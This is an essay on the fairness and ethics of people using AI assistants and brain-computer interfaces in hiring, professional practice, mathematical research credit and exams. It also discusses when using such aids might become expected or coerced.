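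Employers can't enforce a ban on AI in cover letters. An honest applicant might spend two hours on a letter while a dishonest one spends five minutes using AI, and the employer would probably prefer the second letter. Employers who try to spot AI also make mistakes. According to the headline of Cawley's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026), 90% of recruiters admit turning away real candidates they thought were AI. The figure doesn't show how many applicants they wrongly rejected, but each mistake harms the person rejected.

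A rule that applicants must disclose their use of AI has a similar weakness. Dishonest applicants will keep quiet if employers hold disclosure against people, and if employers don't, they learn little from it. The outcome may also depend on the recruiter, since those who rarely used AI gave candidates much less credit for AI skills in the hiring experiment and might be equally unimpressed by an honest admission of AI help. Sonar's version is better than a simple declaration because interviewers question applicants about their work. Interviewers can then check whether applicants understand the work, which is what Sonar wants to know, even if applicants lie about how they wrote it.

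If an employer gives every candidate the same AI assistant, nobody has a reason to hide using it, and differences in what candidates can afford matter less. Candidates who already know the assistant still have an advantage, so the employer must let everyone practise with it. The employer must also set tasks that the assistant can't complete alone. Universities must do both for exams that allow AI. Canva instead lets candidates choose among tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude. They can work as they normally do, but this may favour those with better subscriptions.

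For most jobs, employers should probably let applicants use AI in cover letters and give no credit for the prose. They can then test a smaller group under supervision, with or without AI depending on which skills the job needs. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, had already added an extra human interview.

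An employer with 1,000 applicants and time to interview 40 will be tempted to pick those with the best track records, which shuts out newcomers. It could reserve ten of the 40 interviews for applicants without a track record and draw lots among those who meet the basic requirements. Some of the ten would turn out to be weak, but the employer could no longer have identified them from their cover letters, because AI can help weak applicants write good ones.

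## Should professionals be free to use AI, or obliged to?

Exams and job interviews compare people, so an aid that helps one candidate can take a place from another. Most professional work doesn't involve such a comparison. A patient having her bowel examined wants the doctor to find any growth that might turn into cancer, and she doesn't care whether the doctor or a computer spots it first. If the doctor refuses to use a helpful computer and misses the growth, she has good reason to complain about that refusal.

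Courts accepted this kind of complaint long before AI. In 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Few tugs then carried radios to receive such warnings, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the American judge Learned Hand held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

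This argument applies to AI only if the aid improves results, the practitioner can supervise it, and clients and patients know enough about its use to object.

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, shows how hard it can be to prove that AI benefits patients. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen. In randomised trials it has helped doctors find more adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. But many of the extra growths are tiny, and nobody has yet shown that fewer patients die. Doctors using the software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures and worry for patients.

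The benefit may also depend on the doctor's experience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the software and in 39.5% with it. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, did not improve. A hospital could therefore make a reasonable case for requiring trainees to use the software, but a much weaker one for requiring senior doctors to use it.

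### What lawyers have to do

The American Bar Association published its first formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. The association did not require lawyers to use AI, but accepted that they might eventually need it to do some tasks competently. Lawyers who use it must understand roughly what it can and can't do, and check its work as thoroughly as the task requires. They need the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A lawyer who charges by the hour may not bill for time that AI saved.

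Later guidance mostly builds on this. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) says that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers, who remain fully responsible for their work. But it predicts that using AI will become "an actual standard of basic competence" as law schools teach it.

Lawyers may become obliged to use AI sooner because they have a duty to charge reasonable fees. If research takes ten hours by hand but three with AI, including the checking, a client whose lawyer refuses to use AI pays for seven extra hours. Some clients might want that, for instance to keep their documents away from a software company. But a lawyer who simply dislikes AI should probably tell clients before they hire her.

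California is considering a stricter rule on supervision that would make lawyers verify every AI output. The proposal came after the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar in August 2025 to consider moving its AI guidance into the formal rules of conduct. It was still far from final in May 2026, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

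The court also asked for guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now covers them. An agent might sort through 1,000 documents before it reports back, and a lawyer with a duty to verify every step would save hardly any time. The duty would work better if it covered only what the lawyer relies on or sends to someone else.

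The New York State Bar Association approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October, with separate guidelines on verification, disclosure, fees and AI agents. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework based on the principle that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

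### Punished for lying

Several lawyers lost their right to practise in 2026 after misusing AI, though dishonesty usually made their position much worse. A Cleveland lawyer filed a brief citing four cases that an AI had invented. When the judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The court fined her $7,500, and in November the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension also covered other misconduct, including her neglect of a roof dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

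In June, a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief containing AI fabrications and false statements about how he had used AI. He asked the Board of Immigration Appeals not to suspend him as well, arguing that it could protect the public by making him disclose or verify his use of AI. The Board suspended him for the same six months in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). This seems right, since a disclosure rule is a poor safeguard against someone who has already lied about his use of AI. Mach (2026) reports in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* that a Canadian tribunal also suspended a lawyer the following month after finding she had lied about using ChatGPT, possibly the country's first suspension based partly on AI use.

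None of these lawyers got into trouble for refusing to use AI. Lawyers can already be penalized for failing to check AI's work, but a duty to use AI is still mostly a prediction.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, similarly advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the care they give. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely in colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues report that the curriculum includes a warning that some doctors may be too averse to algorithms to use them well.

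### Why a licence might still test people without AI

If doctors will always have detection software at work, it may seem pointless to test them without it. But the test can reveal differences that the software would hide. In an invented example, 100 patients each have one adenoma. The software finds 90 of them. A skilled doctor working alone finds 70, and a weaker doctor finds 50. If each doctor is just as good at finding the ten that the software misses, the results are:

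| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled doctor | 97 | 70 |
| Weaker doctor | 95 | 50 |

A test with the software would barely distinguish the two doctors. But when the software fails, the weaker doctor misses 20 more adenomas. Both doctors might also do worse with the software than the example assumes, because doctors may overlook the same growths as the software or look less carefully when it marks nothing.

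Lawyers need unaided knowledge for much the same reason. Anyone can look up whether a case exists. But the Ohio lawyer's brief also misrepresented the significance of seven other cases, and noticing that kind of mistake takes some legal knowledge.

An unaided licensing exam, though, shows only what somebody could do on the day, which may have been 30 years ago. If working with AI gradually weakens people's skills, a single exam at the start of a career won't detect the decline.

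### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study from Poland. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced detection software. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

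If the patients were similar, about six in every 100 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would previously have found. But the study was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal changes, other trends over time or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

The Norwegian trial found no significant drop in detection rates. After the software was gone, the experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.3% at the start. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this was not significant either, and their later patients were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease.

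Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients. Doctors who are used to seeing polyps marked on the screen might search less actively when the marks are missing, but recover once the software is permanently removed. This fits an earlier experiment, which found that doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software much, since it hadn't improved their results.

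The trial also can't rule out a substantial loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This group was also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, but it has the same problem.

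Even a real loss of skill would not necessarily be a reason to stop using AI. Suppose relying on the software turns the skilled doctor in the table into the weaker one. She then finds 95 adenomas instead of 70 when the software works, but only 50 when it doesn't. Her patients are better off on average as long as it works for more than about 44% of them.

Hospitals could still limit the loss of skill by switching the software off for a few randomly chosen procedures and recording the results. This would give doctors practice and reveal any decline. It would also deprive some patients of the software, which is easier to justify with experienced doctors if, as in Norway, the software doesn't help those doctors much.

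### Who gets the credit for a theorem?

Professionals do compete for posts, prizes and recognition. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has changed that competition very quickly. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of every possible link in a network, such an algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects everything. Theirs runs in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had tried to find one like it for decades.

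The authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They had checked, simplified and clarified the proof. Aaronson (2026) quoted the statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and added that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

The algorithm is as useful to people who use networks as if Moshkovitz had found it, but its discovery is less welcome to people whose careers depend on finding such things first. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and related fields in September and early October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of those who answered, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple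 of months. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been keener to respond, and its organisers don't present it as rigorous research.

Respondents gave examples of this rivalry in their written answers. One respondent's research group showed a visiting student unfinished work that it had chosen to do largely without AI. The student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Other respondents had become reluctant to discuss their work or list open problems in their papers, because somebody might give the problems to an AI. The whole field loses when mathematicians keep their problems secret, because they get less help from each other.

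Respondents also worried about what employers would count. A student who avoided AI said that students who used it had more publications, and doubted that they were honest about how much they used it. Another respondent said that the proofs they had written up after AI discovered them were "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them". Not everyone was unhappy. One respondent hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly, and another had always cared more about learning the answer than about finding it.

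Prize committees face a similar decision. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s. A prize for the result might go to the people who built the systems, just as half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two developers of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a prize meant to encourage young mathematicians would do little good if it went to whichever company had the strongest model.

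### What journals ask authors to disclose

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled in 2023 that an AI cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The committee requires human authors to describe how they used AI. *Nature* also refused to accept AI as an author that year, and asked researchers to document their use of language models.

These rules make it clear who must answer for mistakes, but the author list may not show who had the ideas. For the spanning tree algorithm, only the authors' statement shows that. Disclosures in other papers vary in detail. *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) describes AI's role in each theorem. AI refined the running-time analysis for the first, helped develop the proofs of the other two, and helped with the language. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path,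 Almost* (2026) names two AI systems that assisted with the writing, and comes with files for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Readers can use those files to confirm that a proof is correct, but not to learn whether its authors understand it.

Understanding is becoming a contribution in its own right. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released 372 major results in October, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Someone who can explain one of them clearly may help other mathematicians more than someone who produces another result.

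### What a hiring committee can learn

A committee reading the spanning tree paper could reasonably conclude that its authors can verify a difficult proof and improve its presentation, but not that they would have found the main ideas themselves. How much this matters depends on the job. The paper is good evidence that they can direct AI systems and explain the results, which may be what the department wants, but it is much weaker evidence of the originality that such a result used to demonstrate.

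AI could make a major published result a weaker sign of originality. Suppose, for example, that one applicant in five is highly original, and that without AI, 60% of those applicants and 10% of the others have published a major result. An applicant with such a result then has a 60% chance of being highly original. If AI raises the two publication rates to 80% and 60%, that chance falls to 25%, only slightly above the 20% chance for an applicant picked at random.

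If a committee ignored any paper whose authors credit AI with the main ideas, it would punish candour, much as employers do when they reject applicants who admit using AI. A student looking for a first post has more to lose by being frank than an established professor does, and so has a reason to describe the AI's ideas as "assistance".

One survey respondent suggested that journals reject papers unless an author can provide a video lecture explaining the work. AI could write the script for a video, so a live talk would be a better test. A committee could ask the applicant why the proof needs a particular assumption. To judge originality, the committee would also have to discuss an unsolved problem and ask what the applicant would try first.

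## What changes when the aid is connected to the brain?

A hiring committee that isn't sure whether an applicant came up with the ideas in a paper can ask the applicant to explain them without a computer. Someone who speaks through a brain-computer interface can't do that, because a computer turns her brain signals into words. Very few people speak this way, but exam boards and employers will probably meet them long before they meet healthy people with implants.

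### Who has an implant, and how well it works

The best record of everyday use comes from a man researchers call T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He had previously typed about six words a minute using a mouse worn on his head.

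| T15's task | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences, making sounds | 31 | Over 99% of words right |
| Copying sentences silently | 50 | 96.5% of words right |
| Everyday use | 56 | 53% of sentences completely right at first |

Writing an exam essay is more like T15's everyday use of the decoder than his copying tests. He corrected about 13% of his everyday sentences, changing 12.7% of the words in them. If his other flawed sentences had a similar error rate, the decoder got roughly 6% of all his everyday words wrong. At that rate, it would get about 30 words wrong in a 500-word essay, compared with four at the 99.2% accuracy of his best copying tests.

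The technology has improved quickly, though. A 2023 system got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of the same size, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Interfaces for writing are slower. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man had produced 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. About 94% of the characters were correct, or over 99% after autocorrection.

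In November 2026 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported turning a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech. A 58-year-old trained singer with ALS also sang a scale through her implant, according to The New York Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026).

Most of these devices are still experimental. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants and now has permission for a larger American trial, but not to sell its implant, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China approved an implant called NEO in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one in July. It helps him move his hand with an external device, according to Liu Qiyu (2026) in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*.

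### Can any of this make healthy people think better?

These implants restore something their users have lost. A healthy person who already talks at 150 words a minute would gain nothing from T15's implant. Paradromics, an American company, says its platform is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but in September 2026 it announced a case of restoration, saying that a woman with motor neurone disease had talked to her grandchildren by phone through its implant.

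The closest thing to an implant that improves thinking comes from epilepsy research. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues studied patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients recalled about 15% more words when a computer stimulated their temporal cortex at moments when it predicted they would forget. The effect may not carry over to people with healthy memories, and no surgeon would implant electrodes in a healthy student to test it.

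Stimulation through the scalp is much easier to test on healthy people. The most common method, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a weak current between electrodes on the head. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no significant effect on any cognitive measure across 59 analyses. A 2016 review of 61 studies by Josefien Dedoncker and colleagues found that healthy people responded faster by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but not more accurately. Exams don't award marks for faster reactions, but if marks rose by the same amount, a candidate in the middle of the ranking would move from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

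Stimulation might work better during training. In 2016 Lauren Mancuso and colleagues found that the combination had a small benefit for working memory, while the benefit of stimulation alone disappeared once they corrected for unpublished results. In 2021 Kristina Horne and colleagues tested stimulation with training in 133 older adults, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and found evidence against any added benefit from the current. Alternating current has produced better results, including memory gains that lasted a month in older people, but a student who wears a stimulation headset to an exam is probably breaking the rules for very little benefit.

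### How an implant differs from an assistant on a screen

An implant requires surgery. In a declaration on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces, Yi Zeng, Kang Sun and Enmeng Lu warn of infection and headaches. Kaushik (2022) explains in *Declaration on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces and augment intelligence* that deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes, can also cause seizures and bleeding in the brain. Electrodes on the surface of the brain may disturb less tissue than ones that penetrate it, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*. A paralysed candidate may reasonably accept these risks in order to talk, and an exam board should not discourage her.

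A candidate can't hand in an implant at the door. T15's electrodes stay in his head, but the decoding takes place in four computers on a trolley. An invigilator could inspect or disconnect these, though disconnecting them would take away his means of speaking. Similarly, turning off someone's deep brain stimulation may bring back their tremor. A rule that every implant must be inactive would exclude both people.

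Observers may also be unable to see an implant in use. T15 came to prefer moving his face without making a sound, and a future user might only have to imagine speaking. An invigilator couldn't tell whether a candidate was answering the question or asking an AI assistant. However, speech implants currently send signals only out of the brain, so the candidate would need something like a screen or an earpiece to receive the assistant's reply. Invigilators would therefore do better to check the computer's network connection than to watch the candidate's face.

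Lastly, checking a brain-connected aid might reveal more than checking a phone. A phone's log shows what somebody typed, but a neural recording might also show what she considered and rejected. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023), Sankaran, Moses and colleagues judged that private thoughts were unlikely to appear in the brain areas that control speech muscles. Two years later, Erin Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech does appear there, though more weakly than attempted speech. They could sometimes detect numbers that participants were counting silently. They also showed that a user could lock the decoder with an imagined password, which would be a sensible feature for an exam.

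Recordings made for one purpose can also be used for another. According to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026), a United Nations report warns that brain signals from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence against the wearer in court. An exam board that recorded brain signals to check a decoder would similarly be tempted to use them in a misconduct hearing.

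### A candidate who answers through an implant

Suppose that Maya, whom a stroke has left paralysed and unable to speak, takes a biology exam using a system like T15's. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Electrodes record the activity of her neurons while she tries to say her answer.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 speech sounds she is attempting, if any.
3. A simple language model, built from counts of how often words follow one another, turns the sounds into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
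4. When she finishes, a fuller version of that model repeats the search, and a large language model rescores the best candidate sentences.
5. Maya reads the result, corrects it if necessary, and has the computer speak or type it.

The language models can add content as well as transcribe. A decoder of this kind chooses the sentence with the highest score, which one can write in simplified form as:

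*score = fit to the brain signals × (probability of the words)^w*

Here *w* is the weight that the designers give to the language model. Suppose the exam asks which kind of cell division produces eggs and sperm. The answer is meiosis, but Maya thinks it is mitosis, which sounds almost the same. When she tries to say "mitosis", her brain signals fit that word slightly better than "meiosis", by 0.6 to 0.4. But the language model makes "meiosis" 20 times more probable in a sentence about eggs and sperm. If *w* is 1, "meiosis" wins by 8 to 0.6, and Maya gets a mark for something she didn't know. If *w* is 0.1, "mitosis" wins by 0.6 to 0.54, and she doesn't get the mark. The same process could lose her a mark by replacing an unusual correct answer with a common mistake.

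The language model matters most when the signal is weak. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), which used a scanner outside the head, decoding worked best with a moderate weight on the language model, and imagined speech needed a higher weight than speech people heard. An examiner may not notice the model's influence, because its mistakes can be fluent. One of T15's sentences came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated "mostly correct".

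Sankaran and colleagues compare this use of a language model to autocorrect. They argue that it usually brings the output closer to what the user meant, so restricting it would not necessarily give users more control. They are more cautious about autocomplete, where the model predicts what comes next. The autocorrect argument is a good one for conversation, where Maya wants to be understood, but in an exam the rare cases where the model corrects a mistake in her biology matter much more.

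Asking Maya to approve each answer doesn't solve the problem. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* distinguishes control over whether speech goes out from control over how it is formulated. Approving or rejecting each sentence gives Maya the first kind. But she may realise that "meiosis" is right only when she sees it on the screen, and then approve it. If the software offers a list of likely alternatives, as Sankaran and colleagues suggest for correcting errors, it turns a written question into a multiple-choice one.

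### What the exam board could switch off or measure

Switching off the language model altogether would be unfair to Maya. A decoder without an external language model got 23.8% of characters wrong on recordings from a person with ALS (Khanday, 2026, *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*). At that rate, a seven-letter word such as "mitosis" would contain one or two wrong letters on average, and the examiner might not be able to tell which kind of cell division she meant.

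The board could instead keep the simple language model and switch off the large one, along with internet access and any suggested words. It could also have the software treat the technical terms in the syllabus as equally probable, so that the choice between "mitosis" and "meiosis" depends only on Maya's brain signals. If the software can't tell from the signals which word she means, she could spell it. T15's system already has a mode in which he says individual letters. *Towards Predictive Communication* describes spelling interfaces that offer whole words after the first few letters, and the board would have to turn that feature off too.

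Before the exam, the board could measure how much biology the decoder supplies. It might ask Maya to copy 50 true statements and 50 false ones, such as "mitosis produces eggs and sperm". If the decoder makes four of the false statements true and four of the true ones false, it is merely inaccurate. If it makes 12 false statements true and only one true one false, it is adding knowledge. Fifty sentences are a small sample, so a decoder that changed none of the false ones in the test might still change up to about 6% in the long run.

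A second check is to run the language model without any brain signals, a kind of control that Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. If the model can answer the questions by itself, the board must restrict it. The board could also save the estimated speech sounds during the exam and decode disputed answers again with less weight on the language model. Saving these sounds would expose less than saving the raw recordings. The board should save them only for the answers that Maya submits, and delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

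Devices that read the brain from outside the skull would be harder to accept at present. *SENSE* (2026) used electrodes on the scalp to try to describe what people were looking at. After the system mistook a mushroom for a flower, its language model could invent details to match. *MindVoice* (2026), which reconstructs speech, often preserved only a few keywords. If Maya used a system like these, the examiner might be marking mostly the language model's work.

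### Applying the comparator test

Under the test from the Leeper case, Maya's implant gives her an unfair advantage only if she does better with it than she would have without her paralysis. Suppose she would have scored 70. She scores 74 with every feature switched on, so the full version fails the test, and 68 with the restricted version, which passes. Her score without paralysis is easier to estimate than Leeper's time on intact legs, because she took exams before her stroke. The board would have no such earlier results for a candidate paralysed from birth.

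But the result of the comparator test doesn't depend on where the marks came from. If Maya would have scored 80 without the stroke, the unrestricted system would pass the test if she scored 74 with it, even if six of those marks were for biology she didn't know. The board should therefore first make sure the answers are hers, much as JCQ did when it refused to let an art candidate's helper do the painting. After that, the comparator test adds little except on speed. Maya might produce words faster than her classmates can write them, but this hardly matters if everyone has enough time to finish.

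### Declarations and laws

Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, consider implants for people with no medical need for them. They think these implants may hold great promise but raise problems of privacy, autonomy and inequality. They conclude that the issue goes beyond practical pros and cons to what we are and ought to be. That conclusion is a good reason to debate enhancement implants before companies sell them, but it doesn't help an exam board decide about Maya, who wants to answer exam questions about cells.

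The Chinese declaration is more specific about competition. It warns that richer people will be more likely to have interfaces, and calls for care to avoid unfairness in education and work. It also says there should be no bias against people who use interfaces. The two principles are compatible in Maya's case, because the board can restrict the language model and let her use the implant. They would conflict if an implant ever made a healthy candidate cleverer, because banning it to protect other candidates would disadvantage the people who use it.

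UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. A school that followed it would have little reason to accept enhancement devices, but it could still accommodate a pupil who needs an interface to communicate.

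Recent national rules deal mainly with data and medical safety. California extended its privacy law to brain data in 2024. By August 2026, a bill to restrict how employers use this data had passed the state Assembly and most of the remaining stages, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). Montana and Connecticut also passed laws on neural data in 2025. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, according to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

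China issued two standards for medical brain-computer interfaces in 2025 and a third in September 2026. The third covers the brain recordings used to train AI in these devices and takes effect in September 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) reports that China also plans to establish clinical guidelines by 2030. These standards may make Maya's implant more reliable, but her best argument for using it in an exam would still come from disability law.

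### Should institutions write rules now?

The best argument for early rules is that without them, applicants may face delay or refusal. Leeper waited eight months to learn what his application should contain. If Maya's exam is in June and nobody knows who decides about implants, a cautious official may refuse. For someone with a disease like T15's, a year's delay could mean losing the chance altogether. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, says it wants rules to anticipate developments in proportion to "both present capabilities and plausible future developments".

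The argument for waiting is that early rules may use the wrong categories. The Chinese declaration associates implants with medicine and headsets with consumers who want to improve their thinking. A board that copied this distinction would misclassify a paralysed candidate who used a headset or a healthy candidate who bought an implant. A ban on devices that send signals into the nervous system would be worse, since it would cover the cochlear implants that many deaf candidates already wear. Technical rules can also go out of date within one person's course of study. T15's team replaced his speech decoder with a different type less than two years after his operation.

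Exam boards could avoid most of these mistakes by writing the procedure now, without listing devices. It should tell candidates whom to ask, how long a decision takes and what data the board will keep. The board should pay for the tests and bear the burden of proof, because few candidates could afford to commission a study of their own decoder. It could then judge each system by what the system adds to an answer, whether or not it is implanted. Rules for healthy people with enhancement implants can wait until some evidence shows that they work.

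## Are people pressed into using aids they would rather do without?

AI assistants are getting harder to refuse, unlike brain implants, which healthy people can simply go without. Some employers now order their staff to use AI, which is explicit coercion. Many workers also face implicit coercion, because they fear falling behind colleagues who use it.

Bioethicists drew this distinction when they discussed stimulant drugs. In *Neurocognitive Enhancement*, Farah, Illes and colleagues (2004) asked what would happen if keeping a job or a school place depended on taking such a drug. They noted that some law already covered explicit pressure, such as a Connecticut statute on school staff who recommend psychiatric drugs for pupils. It was harder to find any law that protected people from having to compete with classmates or colleagues who took the drugs, and they doubted that people would want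 one. They argued that a ban would also be coercive, because it would stop people from safely improving themselves.

By 2008 almost 7% of American university students had used prescription stimulants to study, according to a survey cited in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, by Greely and co-authors. They wanted to stop employers, schools and governments from requiring enhancement, except in particular jobs where it would make people much safer. They asked, for instance, whether it would be wrong to require a very safe drug that helped surgeons save more patients. They also wanted policy to discourage implicit coercion, and asked unions and professional bodies to help write guidelines.

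The bioethicist Jacob Appel called for laws to stop employers from compelling staff to take smart drugs, but he also told Maclean's that people should be free to enhance themselves "all they want" (*Will employers pressure staff to take brain boosters?*). That freedom is compatible with a ban on direct orders from employers but not with a ban on implicit coercion, because the implicit pressure comes from other people's free choices.

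Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, argues that managers who expect their staff to use an enhancer are coercing them directly, even if they only drop hints. Something similar may be happening with AI, where employees can face requirements that are difficult to object to because nobody has announced them. Half of the companies that added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told the employees, according to a report covered by Dobson (2026) in *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’*.

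### A game with two candidates

A simple game shows how people can end up using an aid that neither of them wants. Nina and Omar are equally good candidates for a job worth 10 to whoever gets it. An aid costs its user 2 in money, effort or discomfort. If only one of them uses the aid, that person gets the job. Otherwise they have equal chances, worth 5 each. The table gives Nina's result first and then Omar's:

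| | Omar abstains | Omar uses the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Nina abstains | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Nina uses the aid | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Omar abstains, Nina gets 8 with the aid and 5 without it. If he uses the aid, she gets 3 with it and nothing without it. Each of them does better with the aid whatever the other does, so they both use it and get 3 each. They would have got 5 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

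Nina and Omar could promise each other to abstain, but each would gain 3 by breaking the promise. Some bioethicists have suggested that workers should refuse enhancers together. Erler doubts that enough people would join in, because many want to get better at their jobs. A penalty would work if users lost more than 3 to it on average. If only one user in ten gets caught, the penalty must exceed 30, three times the value of the job.

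The result changes if the aid is useful for something besides getting ahead. Suppose it also gives its user a benefit worth 3, perhaps by teaching them something. If both use it, each now gets 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, more than the 5 each would get if neither did. Competition still pushes them both to use the aid, but they are glad of the result.

An aid can benefit most people and still leave a reluctant minority much worse off. If Nina's dislike of using the aid takes 7 off her payoff, she still does better with it than without it. When Omar uses it too, she gets 1 by using it and nothing by refusing, but she would have had 5 if the aid did not exist. If her dislike took off more than 8, she would refuse and lose the job to Omar.

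### When the aid keeps improving

Nina and Omar choose once, between using one aid and using none. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what happens when a better aid comes out every few years and people cannot replace the one they have. In this "enhanced rat race", each cohort enters the job market with better enhancements than the previous cohort and outcompetes it. Sparrow thinks people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years with their abilities at their peak relative to other people's. In the rat race, this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

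The argument holds only if enhancements improve quickly, at roughly the pace of consumer electronics, and people can't replace old ones but are still competing for jobs and status. If enhancements took decades to improve, becoming obsolete would feel much like ordinary ageing. The argument also applies to people who didn't choose an enhancement in order to compete. Someone who got a memory implant purely to learn poetry would still have to compete for jobs with younger people who have better implants.

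AI assistants improve quickly, but people can switch to newer ones. When a developer releases a new model, a 55-year-old accountant can start using it on the same day as a new graduate. Sparrow accepts that a rat race is less of a worry for aids that people can replace, such as most drugs and powered exoskeletons.

Assistants could still cause two of the problems Sparrow describes, cost and dependence. The newest version of a technology may stay expensive even as older versions get cheaper, so some people would always be behind. Sparrow also imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant stops working, that person is worse off than if they had never had it. A student who had always written with an assistant would have a similar problem if she lost access to it.

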